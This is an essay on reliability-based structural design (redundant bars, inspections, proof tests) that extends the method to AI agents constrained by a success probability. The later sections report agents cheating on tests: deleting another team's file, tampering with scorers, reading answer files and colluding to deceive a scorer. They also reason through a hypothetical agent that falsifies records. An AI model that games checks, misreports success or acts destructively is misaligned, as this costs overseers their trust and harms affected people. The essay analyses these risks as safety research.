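*Optimal Design of Redundant Structural Systems* (Beck, 2020) uses optimization to determine whether a structure should have one bar or two. The bars hang side by side and share a load in proportion to their cross-sectional areas. Each has a connection with a latent failure probability p_L, which covers causes such as poor workmanship, assembly mistakes and unanticipated loads. Beck assumes that a separate risk analysis provides the value of p_L.

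The structure has to survive two loads in turn, each the largest in a period of operation. The standard deviation of the load is 30% of its mean, and that of the strength is usually 10% of its mean. A connection can fail only when it first takes load. If one fails, the other bar has to carry the whole load, and in half of the cases a jolt makes that load 30% larger.

The optimization problem is:

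minimize a₁μ₁ + a₂μ₂

subject to P_sys(a₁, a₂) ≤ P_T

Here a₁ and a₂ are the areas, μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean strengths of the two materials, and P_T is the permitted failure probability of the whole system. Beck assumes that a material's price is proportional to its strength, so the sum represents the cost of materials. Either area can be zero, which means that the optimizer is free to delete a bar. The failure probability of the system is

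P_sys = (1 − p_L)²·B + p_L(1 − p_L)(R₁ + R₂) + p_L²

B is the probability that the bars themselves fail, together or one after the other, when both connections hold. R₁ and R₂ are each bar's probability of failing if it has to carry the load alone. A bar with no area is certain to fail, so without a second bar R₂ is 1 and P_sys cannot fall below p_L. If p_L is 1 in 1,000, β cannot exceed 3.09.

Beck found that one bar was about as good as two when the target β was below 3.09, or when the latent failure probability was zero. The optimizer could then move material between the bars with practically no penalty. Above 3.09, every optimal design had two bars. The latent failure probability affected the designs more than anything else Beck varied, including the jolt, the brittleness of the material and the correlation between the bars' strengths. Beck calls the need for a second bar obvious in retrospect,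 but found no earlier study of optimal design that demonstrated it.

### A second bar for the bar in tension

The same thing happens to the bar in tension if each connection fails with probability 1 in 1,000. The table assumes a single load, ductile bars (which keep pulling after they yield) and independent strengths:

| Design | Total area | Failures per 100,000 | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bar | 2.63 | 107 | 3.07 |
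| One larger bar | 3.37 | 100 | 3.09 |
| Two bars of 1.32 | 2.63 | 40 | 3.35 |
| Two bars of 1.68 | 3.37 | 7 | 3.80 |

Adding 28% more steel to the single bar hardly reduces its failure probability, but dividing the same total amount of steel between two equal bars meets the target reliability index of 3.8.

Each of these two bars, with an area of 1.68, fails about 3.6% of the time if it has to carry the whole load, which is a β of only 1.8. This is good enough because a bar has to carry the load alone only about 1 time in 500. But each bar must still be able to carry the whole load in most cases. If the original bar is split in half, each half fails 19% of the time when alone, and the pair misses the target. If the load arrives with Beck's 30% jolt, each bar has to be 30% larger, and the pair then needs 66% more steel than the original bar.

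An engineer may not know the latent failure probability very precisely. Beck, da Silva and Miguel (2023), in *The latent failure probability*, describe it as a subjective estimate that the analysis team adds to the calculated failure probability of each member. They argue that structures need redundancy because of non-technical factors such as gross errors and misuse, rather than variation in loads and strengths. A rough estimate may be enough to choose between one bar and two. With a target reliability index of 3.8, the engineer only has to judge whether a connection's probability of failure is above 7 in 100,000. If it is, no single bar can meet the target.

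Beck also solved a version of the problem with no target, minimizing the cost of materials plus the expected cost of failure. In that version, a second bar strong enough to serve as a backup was worth its cost only when bad connections were fairly common. A sudden collapse cost 100 times as much as the materials of a reference structure, and a gradual one, which gives people time to leave, cost 20 times as much. With a p_L of 1 in 1,000, two identical materials and no jolt, the cheapest design had two bars, each with a mean strength 1.11 times the mean load. Either bar would fail about 37% of the time if it had to carry one load alone, so the pair provided little backup. With a p_L of 1 in 100, the ratio rose to 1.46, or 1.77 with the jolt.

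### Causes that disable both bars

Beck's formula uses p_L² for the probability of losing both connections, which is correct only if they fail independently. If one crew installs both pins from the same wrong drawing, both bars can fall, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose a tenth of connection failures have a cause that disables both connections. The structure then loses both 1 time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent. The two bars of 1.68 now fail 17 times in 100,000 instead of 7. Larger bars cannot bring this below 10 in 100,000, which is a β of 3.72, and neither can a third bar if the same mistake disables it. If shared causes account for more than about 7% of connection failures, the structure cannot reach a β of 3.8.

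Beck acknowledges that unanticipated loads can affect many members at once, citing the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and the World Trade Center. One remedy is to divide a structure into compartments, so that different parts have independent latent failure probabilities. Beck also notes that connection failures depend on the type of connection and the experience of the crew. A welded connection and a bolted one, installed by different crews, should therefore share fewer causes of failure. An error in the load assumed in both crews' drawings would still affect both connections.

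### How many members and how many inspections

A second bar protects the structure only until it is lost too, so someone has to notice the first loss. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dependency Between Optimal Redundancy and Optimal Inspection of Structural Systems*, looked for the cheapest combination of members and inspections. Their structure has n equal members that share a load. Each member is lost at an average rate of λ_L per year, for example through fatigue or a gross error that passed quality control. An inspection finds any lost member, which is repaired immediately.

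If t is the time between inspections, a lost member stays missing for t/2 on average. The rate at which the damaged structure collapses is therefore

λ_S · nλ_L · (t/2) · P[S > R(n − 1)]

where λ_S is the number of loads per year and the last term is the probability that a load exceeds the strength of the remaining n − 1 members. With four members and a λ_L of 0.01, the structure loses a member about once in 25 years. If inspections are ten years apart, a member is missing about 20% of the time. With yearly inspections this falls to 2%, and the risk of collapse from this cause falls by the same factor of ten.

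The researchers kept the total amount of material at the level that gave the undamaged structure a yearly β of 3. Each inspection cost 100 units of money plus 10 for each member, and a collapse cost 100,000. They then varied λ_L from 0.001 to 0.1 and found different patterns for two kinds of material:

- **Brittle members** carry nothing after they break. As losses became more frequent, the best number of members and the best number of inspections both rose.
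- **Ductile members** keep carrying load after they yield. As losses became more frequent, the best number of inspections rose but the best number of members fell.

(The paper's abstract says that both numbers rise, which is true only for the brittle members.)

An extra member makes each loss less serious, because the remaining members have less load to take over. But the extra member can also be lost, and it has to be inspected. This may be why the ductile structures had fewer members when losses were frequent. Overall, the best ductile structures had more members and fewer inspections than the best brittle ones.

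The best design also depended on the correlation between the members' strengths. With ductile members, it had fewer members and more inspections as the correlation rose. With brittle members, the correlation had little effect until it reached 0.9, where the best design had more members and fewer inspections.

An engineer who chooses the number of members first and leaves inspections to someone else can therefore miss the cheapest combination. The model is also optimistic because it assumes that inspections find every lost member. If each inspection finds a lost member only half the time, the member stays missing for an average of 1.5t instead of 0.5t, which triples the risk from damaged structures. A schedule based on perfect inspections would then include too few of them.

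### Designing for the loss of a column

Some building rules require redundancy without estimating how likely a structural element is to be lost. Britain was the first country to explicitly address progressive collapse, the spread of local damage through a building, in its standards. According to the 2005 edition of *UFC 4-023-03*, a US Defense Department design rule, the 1968 collapse of the Ronan Point apartment building started this work, and IRA bombings added impetus. One British method is the alternate path method, in which the designer removes a structural element from the model and shows that the rest of the building can bridge the gap without too much damage. Another is to tie the parts of the building together.

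The current American edition, *UFC 4-023-03 Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse, with Change 4* (2009), was last revised in June 2024. It covers all buildings of three or more storeys, regardless of the open ground between them and a possible bomb. The 2005 edition's commentary describes the requirements as "threat-independent".

Beck points out that removing a column in this way is equivalent to assuming that its loss is certain. A full risk analysis would instead multiply the probability of an explosion or crash by the probability that it destroys the column, and the product may be tiny. *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis of frame structures considering progressive collapse* objects that bridging over a lost column raises construction costs and that many structures are unlikely targets.

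Suppose the extra strength costs $200,000 and prevents a collapse that would cost $50 million. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself over 50 years if the yearly probability of losing a column is above 8 in 100,000. If the yearly probability is 1 in a million, the expected saving over the 50 years is only $2,500. Beck cites a risk analysis of terrorism which found that protecting every public building in the United States against the loss of a column may not be worth the cost. Another found the same for protecting iconic bridges against improvised bombs when the probability of an attack was below about 1 in 10,000.

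Requiring a building to survive the loss of any one column avoids the need for an estimate of the probability of a bomb, which might be little better than a guess. The rule also protects against any other cause that removes the same column, including a design error or a lorry crash. A compromise would be to require it only where losses are more likely. Beck gives the examples of columns at a public entrance, where a bomber could get close, and corner columns next to two lanes of traffic. But a building that meets the rule may still collapse if a single event destroys several columns.

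### Proof tests

In a proof test, engineers load a finished component before it enters service and reject it if it fails. Very weak components never reach service, so the test cuts off the lower tail of the strength distribution. It can also find defects unrelated to the component's size, such as a missing pin.

For the bar in tension, a proof test can require much less steel than adding a second bar. Suppose the test finds 99% of the bad connections and does not harm the good ones. The latent failure probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and a single bar with an area of 2.66 meets the target of 3.8. That takes 1% more steel than the original bar, compared with 28% more for the pair. But no single bar can meet the target unless the test finds at least 93% of the bad connections. The test also doesn't protect against a connection that corrodes ten years later, whereas a second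 bar might still hold the load.

Venter and Scotti, in *Accounting for Proof Test Data in a Reliability Based Design Optimization Framework*, designed components and their proof tests together. Scotti works at NASA, which tests virtually all its components before they enter service. Their problem is:

minimize weight

subject to P(failure in service, given that the component passed) ≤ P_T

P(failing the test) ≤ P_test

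The optimizer chooses the component's dimensions and the test load. A limit on the probability of test failure stops it from choosing a flimsy design that would usually break in the test.

Their main example was a three-step beam fixed at one end, with a permitted failure probability of 1 in 10 million. Allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing the test made the beam about 8% lighter than RBDO without the test. Accepting a higher chance gave diminishing returns. The optimizer also chose a test load just below the limit load (three standard deviations above the average load in service), whereas standard practice is to test at 1.2 times the limit load.

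The saving depends on the assumption that a component is undamaged if it passes the test. An ordinary proof test makes a structure safer than its design calculations show, but an optimizer that takes the test into account removes material until that extra safety is gone.

### Prototype tests

Testing a prototype until it breaks can reveal a failure mode that the designer left out. Aircraft makers do this in stages, starting with small samples of material, then structural elements such as joints and panels, and finally the assembled structure. An unexpected failure is easier to explain in a simple part, and cheaper to fix before the rest of the structure is designed around it.

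Matsumura and colleagues simulated 1,000 designers working on the same aircraft element. In 100 of the designs, an effect missing from the model made the calculated stress 25% lower than the true stress. Each designer loaded three specimens to failure and rejected the design if the weakest could not carry 1.4 times the largest expected flight load.

This test caught 98 of the 100 flawed designs, and the average failure probability of the remaining designs was about 7 in 100 million, down from 6 in a million. It caught so many because its load included the safety factor of 1.4, so the only remaining margin was a factor of about 1.19, which came from cautious assumptions about the material. An error of 25% reduces that margin to 0.89, so a typical flawed element breaks before it reaches the required load. A test of the assembled structure then caught one more flawed design.

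The element test also rejected 262 of the 900 sound designs, or 29%. Some of these rejections were useful, because the sound designs also had errors, though within the range their designers expected. But each rejection would mean more work, which the simulation did not include.

The 98% figure applies only to flaws that show up under the test load. Pulling on a specimen cannot show that a bridge deck will sway in the wind. Similarly, the dancers' test of the Paris footbridge did not detect its swaying because it did not reproduce the way people walk on a moving deck.

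### Planning for a redesign

Engineers who expect to test a design and change it can decide in advance how cautious the first version should be. Price, Kim and colleagues studied this in *Deciding Degree of Conservativeness in Initial Design Considering Risk of Future Redesign*, using a bar in tension that had to have an average failure probability of 1 in 100,000. The model of the bar's strength could be wrong by up to about 22% of the mean strength in either direction. A later test would measure the error, but could itself be wrong by half as much.

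Without a test or redesign, the bar would need an area of about 169 mm². The researchers compared two strategies, each with a 20% chance of redesign:

| Strategy | First design | Average area if redesigned | Overall average area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start light, add material if the test shows danger | 155.5 mm² | 191.2 mm² | 162.7 mm² |
| Start heavy, remove material if the test shows excess | 170.7 mm² | 109.4 mm² | 158.4 mm² |

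Both strategies met the reliability target and saved material on average, about 4% for starting light and 6% for starting heavy. Starting heavy worked better unless the test was very accurate, in which case starting light did. Price and colleagues suggest that starting light may be preferable when the two save similar amounts, because the changes after a failed test are smaller and so probably cheaper.

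*Accounting for future redesign to balance performance and development costs* (Villanueva, Haftka and Sankar, 2013) applied the same idea to a heat-shield panel for a reusable spacecraft. The panel fails if its inner face gets too hot. Without redesign, it needed a mass of 25.3 kg per square metre to keep the average failure probability at 1 in 10,000. Starting with a heavy design reduced the average mass to 25.2 kg per square metre with an 8% chance of redesign, and to nearly 24.7 kg with a 27% chance. Starting with a light one required at least a 27% chance of redesign to reach 25.2 kg. *Reliability Based Design Optimization Modeling Future Redesign With Different Epistemic Uncertainty Treatments*, a related study of a heat-shield panel, reports that planning for redesign cut the extra mass needed to guard against model error from 2.7% to 1.2%.

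These savings are modest and depend on how wrong the engineer's model is. Villanueva and colleagues also tested a case in which the model was twice as accurate as the engineer believed. An engineer who expected a 20% chance of redesign and a saving of 0.51 kg would actually have had a 0.3% chance and a saving of 0.09 kg. The first design was too heavy, but usually not by enough to trigger a redesign.

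Price and colleagues also assume that the model's error is the same for every design, which lets them use a test of the first bar to correct the calculation for the second. They acknowledge that this assumption is less reasonable when the redesign is large. In their heavy-first strategy, an average redesign removes more than a third of the bar's area. The thinner bar could fail in a way that the test of the thicker one did not reveal, so the engineer may have to test the thinner bar too.

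## Applying the method to AI agents

The engineer's problem was to minimize c(d) subject to P[gₖ(d, X) ≤ 0] ≤ pₖ for every limit state k.

For a success-constrained agent, let π be a plan, e(π) the effort it takes and q the required probability of success. The agent predicts the results of each plan with a world model, M. Its problem is to

minimize e(π)

subject to P_M[the task fails | π] ≤ 1 − q

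The parts correspond like this:

| Structure | Agent |
|---|---|
| Design d | Plan π |
| Cost or weight c(d) | Effort e(π) |
| Limit states gₖ | Definition of task failure |
| Probability model of loads and strengths | World model M |
| Permitted failure probability pₖ | 1 − q |

An engineer writes separate limit states for cracking, sagging, buckling and collapse. Someone who sends an agent on an errand often defines only one kind of failure, failing to complete it. The target may also be much looser. The parcel agent's 0.99 corresponds to a β of 2.3, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary European building over 50 years.

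### Why the agent minimizes effort

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article on AI alignment, uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice to explain the need for a threshold. A broomstick scores one point if a cauldron is full by 1 pm and nothing otherwise. If it maximizes its expected score, it can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always raises the probability slightly, so the broomstick keeps pouring even after the cauldron looks full, until the workshop floods.

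Suppose instead that any plan with at least a 95% chance of success is acceptable. The broomstick can now fill the cauldron and stop, but it can also flood the workshop, because both plans pass. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the general point, associated with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a success probability of 0.99999999 is also above 0.95. The threshold excludes plans that are too likely to fail but not extreme ones, so the agent needs another rule for choosing among the plans that pass, such as minimizing effort. Engineers also need a second rule, since a solid block of steel would meet most strength targets.

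A designer could measure effort by energy, money, time or the amount of change to the surroundings, but each measure leaves something out. Arbital warns that an agent which minimizes its impact as hard as it can may exploit even a subtle flaw in the measure. Another problem is that an agent might need very little effort to build a second, more powerful AI. Both problems resemble structural engineers' experience with optimizers, but this comparison is an inference from their similar form, since Arbital's articles do not mention structures.

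### Aiming for an interval instead

Researchers on the SatisfIA project study agents that are given a target for the expected value of some quantity, or an interval in which that value must fall, and that do not maximize anything about the state of the world. Many plans usually qualify, and the researchers use this freedom to favour plans that look safe by general criteria, such as how much the agent changes its surroundings. A success-constrained agent uses the same freedom to save effort.

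In one of their examples, an agent should bring home 2.5 apples on average, but the market sells apples in packs of three. The agent can go to the market and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and stay at home otherwise. In longer tasks, it works out at each step which expected totals it can still reach, then randomizes between an action that would fall short of the target and one that would overshoot it. The researchers prove that this meets the target on average, provided that the world model is correct. (The same condition applies to a calculated β.)

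A success probability fits this scheme if success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An interval with an upper limit would rule out the 0.99999999 plan directly, but it could also make the agent fail on purpose. Suppose the parcel agent must succeed with a probability between 0.99 and 0.995, and its only options are a delivery that works 99.99% of the time and staying at home. To get down to 0.995, it has to stay at home in about one of every 200 tasks.

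The safety criteria can also fail. The researchers considered an agent that had to collect 14 apples in a week and could pick at most six a day. They tried two simple criteria meant to discourage extreme actions. Under one, the agent picked six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and then rested. Under the other, it did nothing for four days and then picked two, six and six apples on the last three. Neither criterion prevented the agent from picking the daily maximum, mainly because both applied to one day at a time.

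The project is developing criteria that look further ahead. Its researchers also advise against strictly minimizing even a combined safety score, since it may omit some aspect of safety. They propose that the agent choose partly at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. A success-constrained agent does not randomize in this way, because it always takes the plan with the least effort.

### Whether the agent ends up at its limit

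If more certainty takes more effort, the agent's constraint should be active for the same reason as the engineer's. An agent with only a few plans may exceed the required probability. Given plans rated at 0.97, 0.991 and 0.9995, it would pick the second if that took less effort than the third.

The closest experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained agents in three simulated environments: a walking robot with a limited battery, a robot that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, and a small frozen lake with icy tiles. Each agent also incurred costs, and the chance of its total cost exceeding a set limit was supposed to be at most 0.02. This table shows how often agents trained with four of the five methods exceeded the limit, with the average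 reward in brackets:

| Method | Battery robot | Hazard robot | Icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.694 (1,321) | 0.512 (69.0) | 0.308 (1.00) |
| Count violations directly | 0.030 (203) | 0.060 (12.1) | 0.041 (0.96) |
| Limit the average of the worst outcomes | 0.038 (123) | 0.015 (6.4) | 0.020 (0.93) |
| Canary, a tightened constraint | 0.002 (81) | 0.011 (4.0) | 0.016 (0.67) |

The figures are averages over the second half of training, across 30 runs per method. Counting violations directly brought the agents close to the limit, but they still committed violations at one and a half to three times the permitted rate. Part of this difficulty also arises when engineers count rare failures in a simulation.

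Canary, the researchers' own method, uses the inequality that earlier gave the bar an area of 41 when the engineer knew only the load's mean and standard deviation. The average cost must be seven standard deviations below the limit to guarantee a violation rate of at most 0.02 under any distribution, compared with about two for a normal distribution.

All 60 Canary runs with the two robots ended slightly beyond this tightened constraint, with typical margins of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations instead of 7. But 56 of them stayed within the original limit of 0.02, because the tightened constraint was stricter than it needed to be. On the lake, by contrast, 22 of the 30 runs stayed within the tightened constraint.

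This is good evidence for keeping a margin, but the margin reduced reward. Canary's agents earned 30% to 67% less than those trained by counting violations, although the comparison favors the agents trained by counting because they broke the limit. A less cautious calculation could have been badly wrong. At the margins the two robots reached, the actual violation rates were about two million and 30,000 times what a normal distribution would have predicted.

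These agents maximized reward under a cap on harm, whereas a success-constrained agent minimizes effort under a cap on the probability of failure. Both problems optimize one quantity while limiting another, so the experiments test that general form, but they do not test the proposed agent.

### Margins that shrink with more data

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, used a margin that depends on how much the agent knows. Their agent controlled a battery in a simulated power network, and the chance of overloading the lines too severely could be at most 0.15. For each candidate policy (a rule for what to do in every situation), the algorithm calculates the chance of violation under the worst model that the data still allow. It picks the best policy that meets a slightly stricter limit. If none does, it returns "UNRESOLVED".

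With 1,500 samples for each combination of situation and action, the algorithm produced a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best permitted policy in all 60. A more cautious method, which limited the average overload, produced no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With a million samples, its return was only about 0.2% below the best.

Lu and Yi also prove that the number of samples needed to certify a policy grows with the inverse square of its distance from the limit. Suppose an evaluator wants to show with 95% confidence that a delivery plan succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the plan's true success rate is 99.9%, about 630 trial deliveries will probably be enough. If it is 99.1%, the evaluator needs roughly 100,000. An agent that reduces effort until its plan only just meets the limit therefore makes the plan very hard to check.

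A margin can also use up the whole budget. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) deals with an agent that manages home energy when electric-vehicle use is uncertain. The method lowers the agent's cost budget by a margin, part of which grows as the permitted violation probability shrinks. Reducing that probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 roughly triples this part of the margin, and a strict enough target leaves a budget below the expected cost. Lowering the budget does not make the training scenarios more varied, so the researchers added adversarial ones.

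### Selection among many plans

The optimizer's curse should also affect an agent that compares many plans. This is an inference from the structural and business examples, since neither Tangri and Calliess nor Lu and Yi measured the effect directly.

Suppose the parcel agent simulates each plan 500 times and accepts it if at most five deliveries fail. A plan with a true success probability of 0.98 has a 6.5% chance of passing. If the agent tries 20 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. Retesting each plan that passes with 500 new simulations reduces the chance of accepting one to about 8%, even if the agent keeps searching after a plan fails the second check.

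Lu and Yi have two ways to handle a policy chosen after seeing the data. One of their algorithms tests the final candidate on fresh trial runs. The other uses a bound that holds for every policy at once, so it remains valid for whichever policy is chosen.

However, both methods correct only for sampling error. If the world model makes every route look faster than it is, neither more simulations nor a bound that covers only the situations in the model will correct the mistake. Real success estimates probably contain both sampling error and model error, and an agent that can simulate millions of plans with little compute will mostly be left with model error, which simulation cannot reduce.

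### Harms outside the success event and the effort measure

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a safety test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

The agent in this test was not success-constrained, but a success-constrained agent could do the same. Asking the other team takes extra effort and does not make the deletion more likely to free up space. The other team's loss counts toward neither the success event nor the effort measure, so the acceptable plan that takes the least effort leaves out asking. The beam designed only for a vertical load lost its sideways strength in the same way.

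Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users of AI agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and one report can have both labels. Nobody has verified the incidents or counted the tasks that went well, so these percentages are not failure rates. Nearly four-fifths of the reported incidents caused negligible or minor harm.

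Minimizing effort should discourage some overeager behaviour, since unrequested work takes effort. But it could make destructive shortcuts more attractive, because deleting something is often easier than moving it. An operator can forbid the harms they foresee, much as an engineer adds a sideways limit state to the beam. This may preserve most of the reduction in effort, but it doesn't protect against harms the operator didn't foresee.

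### The parcel and the closed road

Suppose the parcel agent needs a success probability of at least 0.99 and picks a plan that it rates at 0.991. The plan uses a road that is closed 2% of the time, a possibility missing from the world model. If a closure always prevents the delivery and is independent of everything else, the true success probability is

0.991 × 0.98 ≈ 0.971

The agent expects 9 failures in 1,000 deliveries but will have about 29. If the operator raises the threshold and the agent finds a plan it rates at 0.999, the plan's true probability of success is only 0.979. Even a plan that could not fail under the model would succeed just 98% of the time, because the closures set a minimum failure rate, as the latent failure probability did for a single bar.

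A second route works better. If it gets the parcel through 95% of the time when the first road is closed, the overall success probability is 0.971 + 0.02 × 0.95, or about 0.990, which just meets the target. As with the two bars, the backup does not have to be very reliable. But if half of the closures affect both routes, the probability falls to 0.981.

An agent whose model includes no road closures would not arrange the second route in advance, because the preparation takes effort and seems to gain nothing. Unlike a bar, an agent can notice a closure and change its plan on the way, but this helps only if it has enough time left. A plan that minimizes time might have the van depart at the last moment that still gives a 0.99 probability of success, which leaves no time for a detour.

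### How agents differ from structures

The operator of the parcel agent could discover the problem from its first 500 deliveries. With a true success rate of 0.971, the chance of ten or more failures in those deliveries is about 91%, compared with about 3% if the rate were 0.99. A delivery company might learn this in a week, far sooner than anyone could check a building's calculated failure probability.

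The advantage disappears for unusual tasks and for failures too severe to allow even once. Engineers can compare many similar beams and bridges, but an agent may get a task that no one has attempted before. An operator who limits a catastrophe to 1 in a million cannot check that limit by waiting for catastrophes and counting them.

Structural loads also rarely respond to the design. A lighter roof does not collect more snow, though pedestrians on the Millennium Bridge did change their steps when the deck moved. An AI agent's environment may normally respond to what the agent does. If thousands of copies of the parcel agent choose the same quick road, they can cause a traffic jam that none of them predicted, and competitors or thieves may adapt to the agents' behavior.

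A more serious difference is that an agent may influence how people measure its success, whereas a beam cannot alter the instruments in a load test. In December 2026, the startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which gives each of 20 models an average rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

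Faisal reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are quite uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. The cache deletion was one example of cheating.

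Even a low rate of cheating matters when the target is 0.99. If an agent recorded success in 99% of its runs, but 4.1% of all runs counted as successes only because it cheated, its real success rate would be about 95%. Cheating rates from test scenarios may not apply to ordinary work.

The gap can be much larger on difficult tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the answers from the test's files. Explicit instructions and warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got passes by cheating under the strictest prompt. Four models cheated more in response to a warning.

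None of these tests used agents designed to minimize effort, but minimizing effort could make matters worse, because a false entry in the delivery records may take less work than a delivery. If the agent's success event is "the records show a delivery", the false entry may also be its most reliable plan.

### Counterparts to codes and inspections

Code calibration would mean running the agent's world model on tasks that people already do with acceptable results. Suppose customers are content with ordinary couriers, and the model assigns the couriers' routes a success probability of 0.97. A target of 0.99 would then require more reliability than customers already accept. If the model instead assigns those routes 0.999, the same target would permit less reliable deliveries than customers are used to. The operator would need to repeat this comparison after updating the world model, just as an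 engineer needs a new target β after changing the load model.

The counterpart to a safety factor could be a higher threshold or a tightened constraint like Canary's. Designers could also require the plan to have a 0.99 probability of success even if every journey took 20% longer than predicted, though this would not have helped with the closed road.

Redundancy needs backups that do not fail for the same reason. A second copy of an agent has the same world model, so it would probably overlook the same closure. Copies may also influence each other. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a scorer. A different method of delivery, or a person who can take over, should share fewer causes of failure with the original agent.

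To inspect the agent's work, the operator could ask recipients whether their parcels arrived instead of relying on the agent's records. Inspection will still miss some failures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats the detected rates as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases.

Researchers have tried the tightened constraints, fresh tests and monitoring, but the other counterparts are inferences. Nobody has yet calibrated a success threshold for agents the way structural code committees calibrated theirs.

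### When a higher threshold does harm

Raising the threshold for an agent is a riskier way to add a margin than adding steel to a bar, because the extra steel mostly stays where it is, while an agent's extra effort can affect other people.

The extra effort may be small at first. Suppose each courier independently fails 5% of the time. Two couriers carrying copies of the same document are enough for a success probability of 0.99, four are enough for 0.9999, and five for 0.999999. Now suppose repairs close all the roads at once 0.5% of the time, and the agent's model includes this. Two couriers still reach 0.99, but no number of couriers can reach 0.999. The agent must either report that it has no acceptable plan or do something about the repairs, such as getting them postponed, which would leave everyone else worse off.

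A high threshold can also lead an agent to cheat. Suppose the best honest plan for making a delivery has a success probability of 0.98, while a false entry in the records would pass as a success with probability 0.999 but take more effort. At a threshold of 0.97, both plans qualify, and the agent makes the delivery because that takes less effort. If an operator raises the threshold to 0.99 for safety, only the false entry qualifies, so the agent falsifies the records.

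Minimizing effort limits these problems only if the measure of effort includes the right things. According to Arbital, an agent might go to tremendous lengths to push the probability of success towards 1. A threshold of 0.999999 creates some of the same pressure even though the agent is not maximizing anything, so an agent that can return "UNRESOLVED" seems much safer than one that must always find a plan.

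### Whether the precedent reassures or misleads

The optimistic case is that an agent required to succeed with a set probability has a stopping point. The method's failures are also familiar, and Canary's results show that some remedies carry over. Everyday tasks also have an advantage over buildings, because operators can compare predicted and actual success within days and depend less on the extreme tails of a distribution.

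However, engineers seldom rely on RBDO alone. Most real structures depend on safety factors, tests and outside checks, so their good record is weak evidence of how an optimizer would perform without these safeguards. The engineer also decides what the optimizer may change. An RBDO routine can make a bar thinner but cannot rewrite the load records, whereas a capable agent may consider plans that its operator never imagined.

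The precedent seems most useful for an agent with a narrow set of actions, a modest required probability of success and an outcome that someone else can check. A courier robot fits that description fairly well. For an agent that can write software, persuade people and create other agents, a more thorough search may find new kinds of failure faster than the operator can add them to the model.
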